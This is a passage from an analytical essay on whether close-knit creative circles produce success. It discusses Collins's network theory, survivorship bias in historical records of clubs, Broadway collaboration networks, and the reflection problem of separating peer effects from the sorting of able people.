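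Even a link to a famous teacher can mislead, because the pupils may have made the teacher famous. Collins himself describes how, in eleventh-century China, the brothers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi brought together the group later known as the Neo-Confucians, and how their efforts retrospectively gave their teacher, Zhou Dunyi, a reputation as its founder. Collins sees a similar pattern with Kant, whose first *Critique* ruled out the kind of philosophy that the German Idealists went on to develop. Fichte and his allies took up Kant's ideas anyway, and in Collins's view they made Kant the figure he became in the history of philosophy. A diagram of either group shows a great teacher followed by great pupils, which looks like evidence that the teacher made the pupils great.

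Collins does not see this as a flaw. He rejects the idea that history is full of deserving but unknown thinkers, because he thinks ideas are creative only to the extent that they hold other people's interest. By this definition, a circle that makes its members' ideas famous has made those members creative. Collins asks readers to look past famous individuals to what he calls, in a passage quoted by Carrigan (2014), "the network of processes which have brought them to our attention".

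That is consistent, but it turns the theory into an account of how ideas get lasting attention. Collins notes that Spinoza entered the ranks of the great philosophers about a hundred years after his death, so by this measure he became more creative after he died. The definition is also little help to someone deciding whether to fund an AI safety hub, because they want safety methods that work, and people may discuss a method for generations even if it doesn't work.

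### Kierkegaard without Copenhagen

This way of drawing networks can distort a single case, such as that of the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855). He published more than ten major works between 1843 and 1848, and later readers came to regard him as the father of existentialism. Collins explains Kierkegaard's ideas and energy by his contact with the German Idealist Friedrich Schelling, whose lectures he attended.

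Gilbert shows that link was weak. Kierkegaard wrote that the lectures disappointed him, and there is no evidence that he tried to talk to Schelling in person. He stopped attending only when he became too busy writing *Either/Or*, his first major work. Many of the book's opening fragments began as notes from his early twenties, and other parts as drafts of articles for Copenhagen journals and newspapers.

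Kierkegaard's main network seems to have been in Copenhagen, where writers and churchmen were arguing about Hegel. The literary critic Johan Ludvig Heiberg was the first to try to popularise Hegel in Denmark. He never obtained a professorship, so he founded popular journals to spread Hegel's ideas. Jakob Mynster, the bishop who headed the State Church and a good friend of Kierkegaard's father, argued that Hegel could not settle theological disputes. Heiberg pressed him to say exactly which parts of Christianity Hegel's language could not express, and Mynster could offer only vague phrases such as "living faith". Writers often conducted these disputes under pseudonyms, and Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* sets two pseudonymous authors against each other without deciding between them.

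However, none of these Danes became a canonical philosopher. Gilbert argues that Collins's method counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts, so it excludes Copenhagen and leaves only the weak link to Schelling to explain Kierkegaard's genius. That link is not enough, so his genius seems unexplained. Collins also writes that "opposition as a value in itself" powered Kierkegaard's creativity. Gilbert considers this a contradiction because it places the source of creativity in Kierkegaard's own emotions, while in Collins's theory creativity needs a group.

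Gilbert is a little hard on Collins here. The diagrams include more than 2,000 minor philosophers, so a person can appear in them without being great. Collins's theory also treats opponents as a source of energy. But a critic or a bishop counts only if they appear in a history of philosophy, and Collins gives most weight to contact with prominent thinkers. The histories mostly leave out Kierkegaard's nearest opponents, who were in Copenhagen.

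Gilbert thinks there is a deeper explanation than face-to-face meetings. He points to strains in Danish court society and to Kierkegaard's unusual upbringing, in which he attended services of both the State Church and the Moravian Brotherhood, a Protestant movement. But the case doesn't show that circles are unimportant. A supporter of the network theory could reply that Copenhagen was just the kind of lively scene the theory predicts, and that Collins missed it because he relied on the canon. Choosing contacts by their fame can hide evidence for the theory as well as create it.

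### Friendships that left no record

Gilbert also says that the Danish philosophers of the time are known only through references in Kierkegaard's work. If so, their conversations had almost no chance of being recorded unless Kierkegaard took part. Gilbert's own source for Heiberg's views on popularising Hegel is a book about Kierkegaard.

Fame often affects which circles and friendships are recorded. Libraries keep a famous person's letters, biographers trace the friends mentioned in them, and scholars find it easier to publish on a major thinker than on a forgotten one. Each new biography can add ties to the famous person's recorded network, while the recorded networks of obscure people stay the same.

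A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Imagine 100 philosophers, each with exactly ten friends among the others, and suppose that five of them become famous for reasons unrelated to friendship. Every friendship that involves a famous person survives in the record, but only some of the friendships between two obscure people do:

| Friendships between obscure people that survive | Recorded friends of a famous philosopher | Average recorded friends of an obscure philosopher | Ratio |
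|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Half | 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| One in ten | 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

In Collins's Greek data, the dominant philosophers average 7.8 contacts in total and the minor ones 1.1, a ratio of about seven. The model produces almost the same ratio if one in ten friendships between obscure people survives in the record, even though everyone in the model has the same number of friends. Without knowing roughly how many friendships have been lost, we cannot tell from the Greek data whether minor philosophers were as well connected as Plato.

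Collins knows that the record is incomplete and devotes an appendix to the subject. He also uses gaps in the record to defend his theory. According to Quinton, Collins argues that the ninth-century philosopher Erigena may look isolated only because historians know so little about the period. That is reasonable, but if Erigena's friends are missing from the record, then even more of the friends of minor philosophers are probably missing, because nobody thought those philosophers worth writing about.

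Better records would help settle the matter. Collins says that too little material survives to show how philosophers of the past interacted face to face. Lundberg replies that Collins later notes in the same book how much documentation exists on contacts and individual lives from the eighteenth century onwards. Yet Collins analyses no letters or diaries even from that period, so he infers emotional energy without observing it. Someone could also check whether the gap in contacts between major and minor philosophers shrinks as records improve. If it does, lost friendships probably explain part of the gap in ancient Greece.

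### Circles that got their names later

Later writers often decide what a circle was called and who belonged to it. In his preface to the Russian edition, Collins says this happened to the "Russian Formalists", a name that literary theorists in France, and later in the English-speaking world, used for several circles active between 1900 and 1930. One was the Society for the Study of Poetic Language in St Petersburg, whose members included Viktor Shklovsky, Yury Tynyanov, Boris Eikhenbaum and Osip Brik. Another was a rival group, the Moscow Linguistic Circle, which included Roman Jakobson, Grigory Vinokur and Boris Tomashevsky.

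The choice of boundary can greatly change a group's density. Suppose the four Petersburg writers were all in regular contact, as were the three in Moscow, but nobody had regular contact with the other city. Each group then has a density of 1. A single circle of all seven has 21 possible pairs, of which only 9 are in contact, so its density is 0.43.

A historian can also make a circle look denser by leaving out its less regular members. Take eight friends who all see one another regularly, and eight occasional visitors who each keep up with two of the friends and nobody else. The full group of 16 has a density of 0.37, but the eight friends alone have a density of 1. If later accounts include only the regulars, readers will think the circle was much closer than it was.

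### How a few cases become standard

Once a circle has a name and an agreed list of members, other writers can easily reuse it as an example. Bolinska and Martin's *The Tragedy of the Canon* examines a similar process in the philosophy of science, where scholars often support general claims about science with a small stock of historical cases. A case can enter that stock for reasons that have little to do with its value as evidence. It may have come up early in a debate, be familiar from other discussions, or involve a prestigious scientist. Sometimes a writer just likes it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, for instance, drew his examples from "the research programmes I admire".

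One of these stock cases comes from a French competition on the behaviour of light, announced in 1817. Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered an essay that treated light as a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light was made of particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot. In the popular version, this surprising prediction led to the acceptance of the wave theory.

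In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources and found that the spot had mattered much less. The prize citation avoided the question of what light is and praised Fresnel's experimental techniques and methods of calculation. The judges who believed in particles kept their view for some time afterwards. The committee was most impressed by how easily Fresnel's theory explained something already known, the way light spreads around a straight edge.

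Bolinska and Martin think such cases cause trouble when scholars choose them to illustrate an idea and later treat them as evidence for it. An illustration can be vivid and simplified, but evidence has to be accurate and relevant. A case is relevant only if its outcome depended on the factor under discussion. Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse supported Einstein's theory, but some historians argue that Eddington, a pacifist, favoured that result because he wanted to restore ties with Germany after the war. If he would have reported it whatever he saw, we can't use the case to learn how scientists weigh evidence. Other historians defend his handling of the data, and if they are right, the case is still useful.

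The same question can be asked of famous circles, though Bolinska and Martin do not discuss them. The Inklings and the Bloomsbury Group both appear in Mulholland's list, in Kelly's, and in the reply to the Fractal advertisement. This repetition adds little evidence, because writers tend to use examples they already know. The important question is whether the members would have produced much the same work if they had never met.

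Familiar cases have the advantage that scholars have often studied them closely, so their weaknesses are easier to find. A newly discovered case may prove unsound once somebody examines it. Still, Bolinska and Martin want more "well-developed cases of boring science" because the existing stock contains too many dramatic breakthroughs. Studies of creative circles could likewise use more cases of unremarkable clubs.

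### What a reader can check

A reader can start by asking where the list of members came from. A minute book, subscription list or exhibition catalogue from the time is much better evidence than a list in a memoir written fifty years later, because whoever wrote it could not know who would become famous. However, a club is more likely to keep its minutes if its members expect to be important.

If the question is whether a circle helped someone write a book, only contacts from before the book was finished should count. This rules out later admirers, and pupils who did more for their teacher's fame than for the teacher's ideas.

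Researchers should also judge success by more than one measure. Prizes, reviews, sales and appointments from the time show what people thought before historians had decided who was important. These can be biased too if a writer's friends wrote the reviews or sat on the committee, so the best judges are people outside the circle. Schopenhauer, who failed as a lecturer and later became famous, would rank very differently on early and late measures. A link between connections and success is more convincing if well-connected people do better on both.

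The record of friendships should cover famous and obscure people equally, as a university register does when it lists every student in a class. Where no such source exists, a researcher can remove everyone known only through one famous person and see whether the famous still have more contacts than the rest. Collins printed his diagrams and lists of names, so other researchers could begin to check how far his results depend on such people.

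## Finding and counting the circles that produced little

Better records of famous circles would still leave out groups that nobody wrote about. One of these was the Trifrontal Society, which three sixteen-year-old boys founded in the Scottish port of Leith in 1821. In their first year they wrote and debated at least 28 essays, including a catalogue of 200 meteors and a discussion of why people enjoy company. They also started a museum, a library and a herbarium. Their meetings grew from one hour to three or four, "while no one was imagining how fast the time was passing".

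Mackie (2021), in *Everyday Corporations*, a history of British clubs, tells the boys' story from their minute books. The society's three members all met regularly, so it had a density of 1, and its long evenings sound like the successful interaction rituals that Collins describes. It later took in more members and renamed itself the Scientific Society of Leith, but it lost momentum when the founders reached 18 and broke up some time after 1826. Neither Mulholland nor Kelly mentions it. Thousands of such forgotten clubs might together make an argument against the network theory that one club can't.

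### How many clubs there were

The historian Peter Clark (2011), in *Spaces, circuits and short-circuits in the 'European Enlightenment'*, thinks England may have had up to 18,000 associations under the Hanoverian kings, who reigned from 1714. London alone had perhaps 3,000 in the late eighteenth century. Even the country town of Maidstone had 12 or 13 types. A London Review of Books article on Clark's *British Clubs and Societies 1580-1800* lists some of them, including a bachelors' club, a card society, a cricket club and a Society for Useful Knowledge that had Benjamin Franklin as a corresponding member.

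Very few of these clubs are remembered today. The Lunar Society of Birmingham is remembered because its members included the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, the engineer James Watt and the chemist Joseph Priestley. So is Samuel Johnson's Literary Club, whose members included Edmund Burke, Edward Gibbon and Adam Smith. Few people could name even 20 English clubs of the period, which would be about one in 900 of Clark's total. Mackie points out that historians can write detailed studies only of clubs like these two, whose members left a lot of writing, and that such studies give a distorted picture of clubs in general.

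Still, the 18,000 clubs are the wrong comparison group for the Lunar Society, because most of them were not trying to produce new ideas. Some rang church bells or played cricket. Many were friendly societies, which paid out money when a member fell ill or died. Counting such clubs as failed creative circles would make the success rate look far too low.

Provincial learned societies are a fairer comparison. Clark describes a cluster of them in eastern England, beginning with the Spalding Gentlemen's Society in 1710 and followed by similar bodies at Peterborough, Boston, Lincoln, Wisbech, Stamford and several smaller places. The Brasenose Society at Stamford, founded soon after 1730, discussed Roman antiquities, meteorology and new engineering equipment. Its members were curious men in a prosperous provincial town, with personal links to other societies and to London, much like the members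 of the Lunar Society later in the century. An explanation that credits the Lunar Society's success to its members meeting and arguing must also account for why the Brasenose Society did not become equally famous.

Clark's total is a poor measure of density because it counts a dining club of twelve and a society of 95 as one association each. He notes that some societies were small, with active members, while others were much larger and most of their members did little more than pay a subscription. The London Review of Books article gives an estimate from 1801 of more than 7,000 friendly societies in England and Wales, with about two-thirds of a million members. That is an average of roughly 95 members per society, most of whom are unlikely to have been in regular contact with one another.

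So even this count does not give the base rate of density. That rate was probably high among learned clubs small enough to fit round a tavern table, but this is a guess, and checking it would take a different kind of count.

### Making a list that includes the failures

A sampling frame is a list of all the groups that could have succeeded, drawn up without regard to whether they did. The researcher has to choose the place and period before choosing any groups. Picking Birmingham in the 1770s because the Lunar Society met nearby would already be selecting for success. A better frame would cover every English town above a certain size, or a random sample of towns.

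The next step is to list every group that appears in records made at the time. Mackie's census does this for more than 9,000 British clubs active between 1650 and 1830. Its sources include archive catalogues, a register of masonic lodges and a collection of eighteenth-century newspapers. Searching the newspapers for the word "club" returned more than 40,000 results, which yielded 1,221 clubs.

Even so, the census misses most clubs. In 1803, official returns to Parliament recorded 9,672 friendly societies in England and Wales, while Mackie's census has 88 for that year, or about 1%. The missing share must vary by type of club. Lodges are well covered because an antiquarian catalogued them, but poor, informal and short-lived clubs seldom left any papers. Clubs that failed quickly are the hardest to find, but they matter most for testing the network theory.

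Mackie's census takes 562 clubs from the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which has entries only for people whom later editors thought notable. This matters little for counting clubs. But a test of whether dense clubs succeed more often would have to exclude the clubs known only from these biographies, which are on the list because a member succeeded.

Two separate lists can help to estimate how many clubs are missing from both. Suppose a newspaper search finds 200 clubs in a county, innkeepers' accounts show 150, and 30 clubs are on both lists. The accounts include 30 of the 200 newspaper clubs, or 15%. If they also include 15% of all clubs, the county had 1,000, of which 680 are on neither list. The true number is likely to be higher, because a prominent club is more likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

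Once the list is ready, the researcher should measure density before looking at results, or give the job to someone who does not know which clubs did well. Membership lists are a poor guide to density because they do not distinguish members who came to every dinner from those who came to only some. Attendance records are better where they survive. The Candlewick Ward Club, a London dining club that began in 1739, kept them. In an article on the club, Mackie describes how a Mr Butler bet a Mr Clark in 1813 about how often he had attended in the past two years, and the club book showed that he had come seven times.

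A researcher with attendance lists still has to decide what counts as regular contact. In a club of twelve that meets every month, six members might come every time and the other six only twice a year, one at a time. If two people are in regular contact when they share at least six meetings a year, only the 15 pairs among the regulars qualify, out of 66 possible pairs, and the density is 0.23. If sharing two meetings is enough, each occasional member is also in contact with all six regulars, which adds 36 pairs and raises the density to 0.77. The researcher has to choose the rule before learning which clubs succeeded, because someone who already knew could easily settle on whichever rule gave the more interesting answer.

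Clubs were liable to fold after the first enthusiasm, according to the London Review of Books article, so a study of clubs that lasted twenty years would leave out most of the failures. It might also mistake an effect of success for its cause, because success gives members a reason to keep coming. The fairest method is to measure density in a club's first year or two, follow every club for the same length of time, and keep the ones that folded in the comparison.

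Clark and Mackie wanted to know how clubs spread and what people used them for, and neither set out to do any of this. But judging by the Candlewick minutes, the work seems possible for at least some ordinary clubs.

### Two chemistry laboratories

On a smaller scale, historians of science have compared a celebrated group with a similar one that disappointed. In 1972 J. B. Morrell compared the research schools of two chemists, Justus Liebig at Giessen in Germany and Thomas Thomson at Glasgow. Both men trained students in university laboratories in the 1820s and 1830s and wanted them to do original research. Liebig's laboratory became a model for teaching chemistry, while Thomson's faded.

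Morrell found several differences between them. Liebig's students analysed organic compounds, a field with plenty left to discover. They used an apparatus he had improved until an ordinary student could get reliable results. Thomson's students analysed minerals and salts, partly to support his view that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Supporting this view required very accurate work, and Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the time, publicly attacked the results.

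Liebig also edited a journal, where his students could publish under their own names. Thomson had given up the journal he edited, and used much of his students' work in his own books. Liebig won growing support from the state, while Thomson had to find much of the money himself. Liebig was by far the more inspiring leader.

Most of these conditions don't depend on who knew whom. A good technique and a new field would help even a student who rarely spoke to the others, and closer friendships in Glasgow would not have made Thomson's atomic weights correct.

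In 1981 Gerald Geison extended the comparison to more research schools. He grouped them in a table by whether they had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, and marked which conditions each had met. Loyalty within the group was only one of these conditions, which also included an inspiring leader, a focused programme, simple techniques, a supply of recruits, access to journals, institutional power and money. The schools that lasted had met most of the conditions, and the failures lacked several.

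Geison defined a research school as a small group of established scientists who work alongside advanced students in continual direct contact. Every school in his table was therefore close-knit, including the ones that failed. The table shows that close-knit groups can fail, and it suggests what else they need, but it can't show whether being close-knit helps because it has no loose groups for comparison.

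This kind of evidence has weaknesses too. Comparing two laboratories that differ in half a dozen ways cannot show which differences mattered. Comparing more schools helps, but Geison's were ones that historians had already thought worth studying, which leaves out the laboratories that attracted no students. Some of the conditions are also easier to see in hindsight, since people seldom call a professor charismatic after his school has collapsed.

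### Broadway's flops

Musicals allow a much larger comparison of successes and failures. Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, studied 474 new musicals written for Broadway between 1945 and 1989, and the 2,092 people who worked on them. Their data include 49 shows that never opened. Omitting these shows would remove failures from the results and working relationships from the network, since people who spend months on a musical get to know one another even if it never opens.

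They used two measures of success. The first was whether a show was a hit, which the trade paper *Variety* defines as earning back its costs. Of the 442 shows with complete data, 24% were hits, 65% were flops that opened and lost money, and 11% never opened. The second measure was the average of the newspaper reviews. The two measures often gave different results. 23% of the best-reviewed shows lost money, while 13% of the worst-reviewed were hits.

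Uzzi and Spiro wanted to know whether shows did better when Broadway as a whole resembled a "small world", a network of tight clusters with short routes between them. They first measured how clustered the network was. They looked at groups of three artists in which one had worked with both of the others, and calculated the share in which those two had also worked together.

The trouble is that a musical closes triangles automatically, because everyone on the creative team works with everyone else. So Uzzi and Spiro compared the real network with a random one that had the same number of artists per show and the same number of shows per artist. If the real network has four times as many closed triangles as the random one, its clustering ratio is 4. They calculated a similar ratio for path length, the average number of steps between two artists. Dividing the clustering ratio by the path-length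 ratio gives a number they call Q. Apart from small rounding differences, it works out like this:

| Year | Triangles closed | Expected by chance | Clustering ratio | Path-length ratio | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 31.1% | 7.4% | 4.15 | 1.37 | 3.01 |
| 1950 | 32.5% | 9.7% | 3.34 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| 1987 | 38.3% | 20.7% | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.33 |

A high Q means that separate teams share many members, and that these links often join people who have worked together before or share a collaborator. Q can be lower even when a network is more clustered. A larger share of triangles was closed in 1987 than in 1947, but Q was less than half as high because chance alone would have closed far more of them in 1987.

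Shows did best when Q was in the middle. Uzzi and Spiro estimate that a musical was about 2.5 times as likely to be a hit at the best value of Q as at the lowest, and reviews followed a similar curve. They argue that when Q is low, good ideas stay within the team that had them, and artists have little reason to trust a stranger's unfamiliar ideas. When Q is high, everyone draws on the same material, old friends give one another work, and newcomers struggle to get in.

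The rising half of this inverted U has much better support than the falling half. In the statistical model, a show's prospects depend on 4.045 × Q − 0.836 × Q², which is highest when Q is 4.045 ÷ (2 × 0.836), or about 2.4. In their text, Uzzi and Spiro put the peak for hits at about 2.6. Q was above 2.6 only from 1945 to 1949, and above 2.4 for only one more year. So the evidence that too much connection does harm comes from a few consecutive years just after the war, when much else about Broadway may have been different. A quadratic curve is also symmetrical, so the fitted curve could turn downwards even if success rose with Q and then levelled off.

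Uzzi and Spiro anticipated part of this objection. They report that a straight line does not fit the data well. They also looked at 1919 to 1930, when Q averaged 4.8 and about 90% of new shows flopped, compared with about 75% when Q was near its best value after the war. They call this evidence circumstantial. That seems right, because the list of early hits came from theatre historians and the 1920s differed from the 1950s in many ways besides the network.

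If 75% of shows flopped when Q was near its best, at most 25% were hits, barely more than the 24% for the whole period. The advantage of a middling Q may therefore depend a good deal on the model's adjustments for things like cast size, the theatre and ticket prices. Those adjustments are reasonable, but the effect is less clear than the curve makes it look.

The results for individual teams matter more to the claim about circles than the results for Broadway as a whole. In an average year, Broadway had about 500 active artists with 29 links each, a density of about 0.06, which is closer to one of Eno's scenes than to the Inklings. The creative team behind one show is much more like a circle. Uzzi and Spiro measured what share of each team's possible pairs had worked together before. Teams with a larger share of repeat pairs did not reliably do better at the box office or with critics. Neither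 did teams whose past collaborators had mostly worked with one another, though there was weak evidence that this helped profits.

The number of hits the team members already had, and how central they were in the wider network, predicted a musical's success. Having worked together before did not, though a history of famous musicals would probably suggest that it did. Stephen Sondheim, Arthur Laurents and Jerome Robbins worked together on *West Side Story* and then on *Gypsy*, and their partnership may have been the reason for their success. But plenty of other artists who had worked together before went on to make flops.

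### Video games and inventors

The Broadway study measures success but not originality, and a conventional musical can make plenty of money. *Game Changer*, a study of video games by de Vaan, Stark and Vedres, measures how distinctive a game was separately from how highly critics rated it, and counts it as a game changer only if it scored well on both. That excludes polished copies of existing games, as well as strange games that critics didn't rate highly.

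They were interested in what they call structural folding, which happens when two close-knit groups share a member. This person belongs fully to both groups and knows how each one works, whereas a go-between carries news from one group to another. The researchers hypothesized that this overlap helps most when the groups have very different knowledge and styles. If two groups have learned the same things from the same games, a shared member has little to offer either.

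In the University of Warwick's *secrets of innovation* (2015), Stark advises people to belong to two knowledgeable teams and use the misunderstandings between them. Stark adds that the balance is hard to get right because nobody can know everyone's history.

This result favours close groups more than the Broadway results do, since both of the overlapping groups are close-knit. But it does not favour a single circle whose members spend all their time with one another. It fits Collins's observation that the most innovative periods were those in which several rival networks met in one place. An organiser who took it seriously would care more about whether some members also belong to a quite different group than about how often members see one another.

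The games study also has a gap, because teams that fell apart halfway through are hard to include. Studios cancel many games before release, and a cancelled game gets no reviews. Uzzi and Spiro could at least count the musicals that were abandoned before opening night.

The small-world idea found less support when researchers tested it in a different field. In *Small Worlds and Regional Innovation*, Fleming, King and Juda (2007) used patents to identify which inventors had collaborated, then compared regions. They found no evidence that regions with a small-world structure, in which close clusters are joined by occasional longer links, were more productive. But they found more innovation where the paths between inventors were shorter and more inventors belonged to one connected network.

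Even those two findings are hard to interpret, because the record of who worked with whom comes from the patents themselves. Each patent with several inventors can add links to the network, so a region that patents more will tend to look better connected, even if the connections did nothing to help. Patents also determine who appears in the record, as fame did for the philosophers' friends, so inventors who worked together for years without patenting anything are missing.

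It is safer to apply the Broadway curve only to Broadway, because if small worlds made people creative in general, the effect should have appeared among inventors too. The studies do not contradict one another outright, since they differ in both the work measured (musicals or patents) and the unit studied (an industry or a region).

Counting failures therefore weakens the claim that closer groups do better. Failed research schools were close-knit too, and repeat partnerships on Broadway had no reliable advantage. A narrower claim about links between close groups holds up best, though the evidence for it is mixed.

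### Why ten successes are too few

None of this settles whether dense circles produce more great breakthroughs, because breakthroughs are much rarer than hits. Uzzi and Spiro had roughly 105 hits to work with. A census of learned clubs might contain ten that changed the history of science, which is too few for even a perfect list to give a precise answer.

Suppose that 8 of the 10 successful clubs were dense, compared with 50 in a random sample of 100 failed clubs. The odds that a successful club was dense are 8 to 2, or 4, and the odds for a failed club are 50 to 50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.8 to 20, so density might multiply a club's odds of success by as much as 20 or might slightly reduce them.

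Finding more failures would hardly narrow the range. With 1,000 failed clubs instead of 100, half of them dense, it would still be about 0.8 to 19. More successes would narrow it much more, to between 1.7 and 9.5 if there were 40 successful clubs, 32 of them dense, and still only 100 failures. A researcher could then be fairly confident that dense clubs succeeded more often.

One way to get more successes is to cover more towns and a longer period, which means many more years in archives. The other is to lower the standard for success, for instance by counting any club with a member who published work that people outside the club took up. That would be quicker, but the comparison can change with the standard, so a careful study would report it for several standards.

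A complete list would also not explain why the dense clubs did better, if they did. Ambitious students travelled to Giessen because Liebig was already well known, and they might have achieved as much elsewhere. Comparing Giessen with every other chemistry laboratory in Europe would not show how much of their success there was due to the laboratory.

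## Separating the talent of members from the effect of the circle

Liebig's students at Giessen may have done well for three reasons. Able students may have chosen Giessen, or Liebig may have picked them. This is sorting, the tendency of able people to join or be admitted to groups of other able people. The students also shared surroundings, such as Liebig's teaching and apparatus, which may have helped them all. And they may have made one another better chemists. That would be a peer effect, a change in one person's work that comes from the presence or quality of others.

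Anyone who wants to repeat Liebig's success needs to know how much of it came from the students' influence on one another, how much from their own talent, and how much from the apparatus. If the students improved one another, bringing similar students together elsewhere should help. If they succeeded simply because they were talented, a new laboratory would mostly move talented people from one place to another. If the apparatus made the difference, buying it would be cheaper than bringing together a similar group.

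*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with a question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. They may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters, which appeal to the same sort of thrill-seeker. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses. An observer would see two friends jump in every case, but holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey was influencing him.

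### A circle in which nobody helps anybody

Sorting by ability alone can produce a very large difference in breakthroughs between a circle and an ordinary group. Suppose that a person in the top 1% of ability has a 1 in 10 chance of making a breakthrough, that anyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and that the people around them don't affect either chance.

Ten people picked at random can expect 10 × (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) breakthroughs, or about 0.011. A circle of ten with five members from the top 1% can expect 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.0001, or about 0.5. The circle does more than 45 times as well, although its members would have achieved as much if they had never met. A circle with one top member would do about nine times as well as the random ten.

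If the circle did help its members, the help would be hard to detect. Suppose it had five members in the top 1% and doubled everyone's chances, so that it could expect one breakthrough instead of half of one. A circle with ten such members who didn't help one another could also expect one breakthrough. To tell the two circles apart, a historian would have to know how many members were in the top 1% before they did the work that made them famous.

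Controlling for a rough measure of ability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all ten members of the first circle scored in the top 5% on a school exam, and the historian compares them with ten outsiders who did too. If everyone in the top 1% of ability scored in the top 5% on the exam, then about one in five of all the people who scored that high are in the top 1% of ability. The ten outsiders would include about two such people and be expected to produce 0.2 breakthroughs. The circle would still look two and a half times as productive, because its members recognised something in one another that the exam didn't measure. A historian who thought the exam had controlled for talent would credit the whole difference to the circle.

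### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed that this difficulty goes deeper than poor measurement. He called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993). Applied to a circle, the simple equation in Manski's 1991 working version becomes:

output = β × (average output of the group) + γ × (own ability) + luck

Here β is the strength of the peer effect, and γ is the amount of output that each unit of ability produces. Averaging over the members makes the luck cancel out, at least in a large group, and rearranging then gives:

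average output = γ × (average ability) ÷ (1 − β)

If β is 0.5, a group whose members would each produce 6 alone will produce 12 each. Every member gains half of the group's average, which raises the average, and so on until it settles at 12. But 12 could also come about in other ways. The next table sets γ to 1 and adds a term for surroundings that all the members share:

| Explanation | Peer effect (β) | Average ability | Boost from surroundings | Average output |
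|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Shared surroundings | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Peer effects | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Someone who knows only the average output cannot tell which row applies. Measuring ability would rule out either the first row or the other two, but it would not distinguish the effect of surroundings from peer effects.

Manski's own result is stronger, because his equation assumes that the researcher can measure ability and that nothing hidden in a group's surroundings affects output. If sorting is complete, so that everyone within a group is equally able, output will be twice ability if γ is 2 and β is 0, and also if γ is 1 and β is 0.5. At the other extreme, if all groups have the same average ability, they also have the same average output, which leaves no strong and weak groups to compare. A researcher can make progress only if sorting is partial, because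 then some equally able people belong to groups of different strength.

The researcher must also know in advance who belonged to which group, because data on output cannot show this. Collins linked Kierkegaard to Schelling, but the people who mattered to Kierkegaard were probably in Copenhagen, and no calculation based on the link to Schelling could have corrected the mistake.

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name "reflection problem" with the example of a person and their mirror image moving together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however many movements they observed, whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or both responded to something else.

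A common kind of evidence for peer effects is almost uninformative. Angrist (2014) points out in *The perils of peer effects* that if a researcher predicts each person's result from the group's average alone, the estimated effect is always exactly 1 when the average includes that person. If the average leaves the person out, the estimate only reflects how alike the members are. The observation that great thinkers tend to know other great thinkers has the same weakness, because all three explanations predict that they will be found together.

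Manski noted in 1991 that many economists regarded social effects as an illusion, while sociologists usually treated them as fundamental. He thought both views survived because it was hard to tell from the available data which was right.

### Why a map of friendships is not enough

Histories of creative circles often record who knew whom and when each person's work appeared, so it might seem possible to trace influence from one friend to another.

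Suppose two poets, Anna and Ben, become friends because they share a taste in books that nobody recorded, and this taste also helps each of them write well. If Ben publishes a fine poem this year, Anna is more likely to publish one next year, even if neither has read the other's work. This is because Ben's poem is a sign of his taste, and their friendship is a sign that Anna shares it.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. When a hidden trait affects both friendship and output, researchers cannot separate influence from likeness with any amount of data on friendships and output, unless they make strong further assumptions. Accounting for Anna's earlier poems or adding a third friend does not help. Researchers need to observe either the traits that affect the poems or the traits that led to the friendship. A club that admitted people by a written rule, and kept the marks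 or votes it used, would come close to letting them observe the second.

*Peer Effects in Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2020) reports that the structure of a network generally solves the reflection problem if shared surroundings can be ruled out. If Anna knows Ben and Ben knows Carl, but Anna has never met Carl, then Carl can affect Anna's work only through Ben. But a circle in which everyone knows everyone else (a density of 1) has no pairs like Anna and Carl, so the closest circles offer the least evidence of this kind.

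### The mathematicians and physicists of Budapest

Hungary produced a surprising number of leading mathematicians and physicists in the early twentieth century. They included the mathematicians Lipót Fejér, George Pólya and Paul Erdős, and five scientists later nicknamed the Martians, Theodore von Kármán, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, John von Neumann and Edward Teller. Most grew up or studied in Budapest. For *A Visit to Hungarian Mathematics*, Hersh and John-Steiner (1993) asked eight people from that mathematical world how such a small, poor country had done it, and heard several explanations.

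One factor was the setting in Hungary, where Jews gained civil rights in 1867, which opened teaching posts in state schools and universities to them. *Teaching and Learning Science in Hungary, 1867–1945* (Frank, 2011) reports that a professorship offered Jewish families a way into respectable society, and that most Hungarian mathematicians of the early twentieth century were Jewish. The best secondary schools copied the German model and employed teachers who did their own research. Von Neumann and Wigner went to the same Lutheran school, where László Rátz taught mathematics. Pólya added that mathematics is the cheapest science, which matters in a poor country.

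Nearly every account mentions two institutions that began in 1894. One was a monthly journal of mathematics problems for secondary schools, which printed the names of the pupils who solved them. The other was a national contest for school leavers, later called the Eötvös Competition. According to *Education and Research*, contestants had four hours to solve three problems and could use any books they liked.

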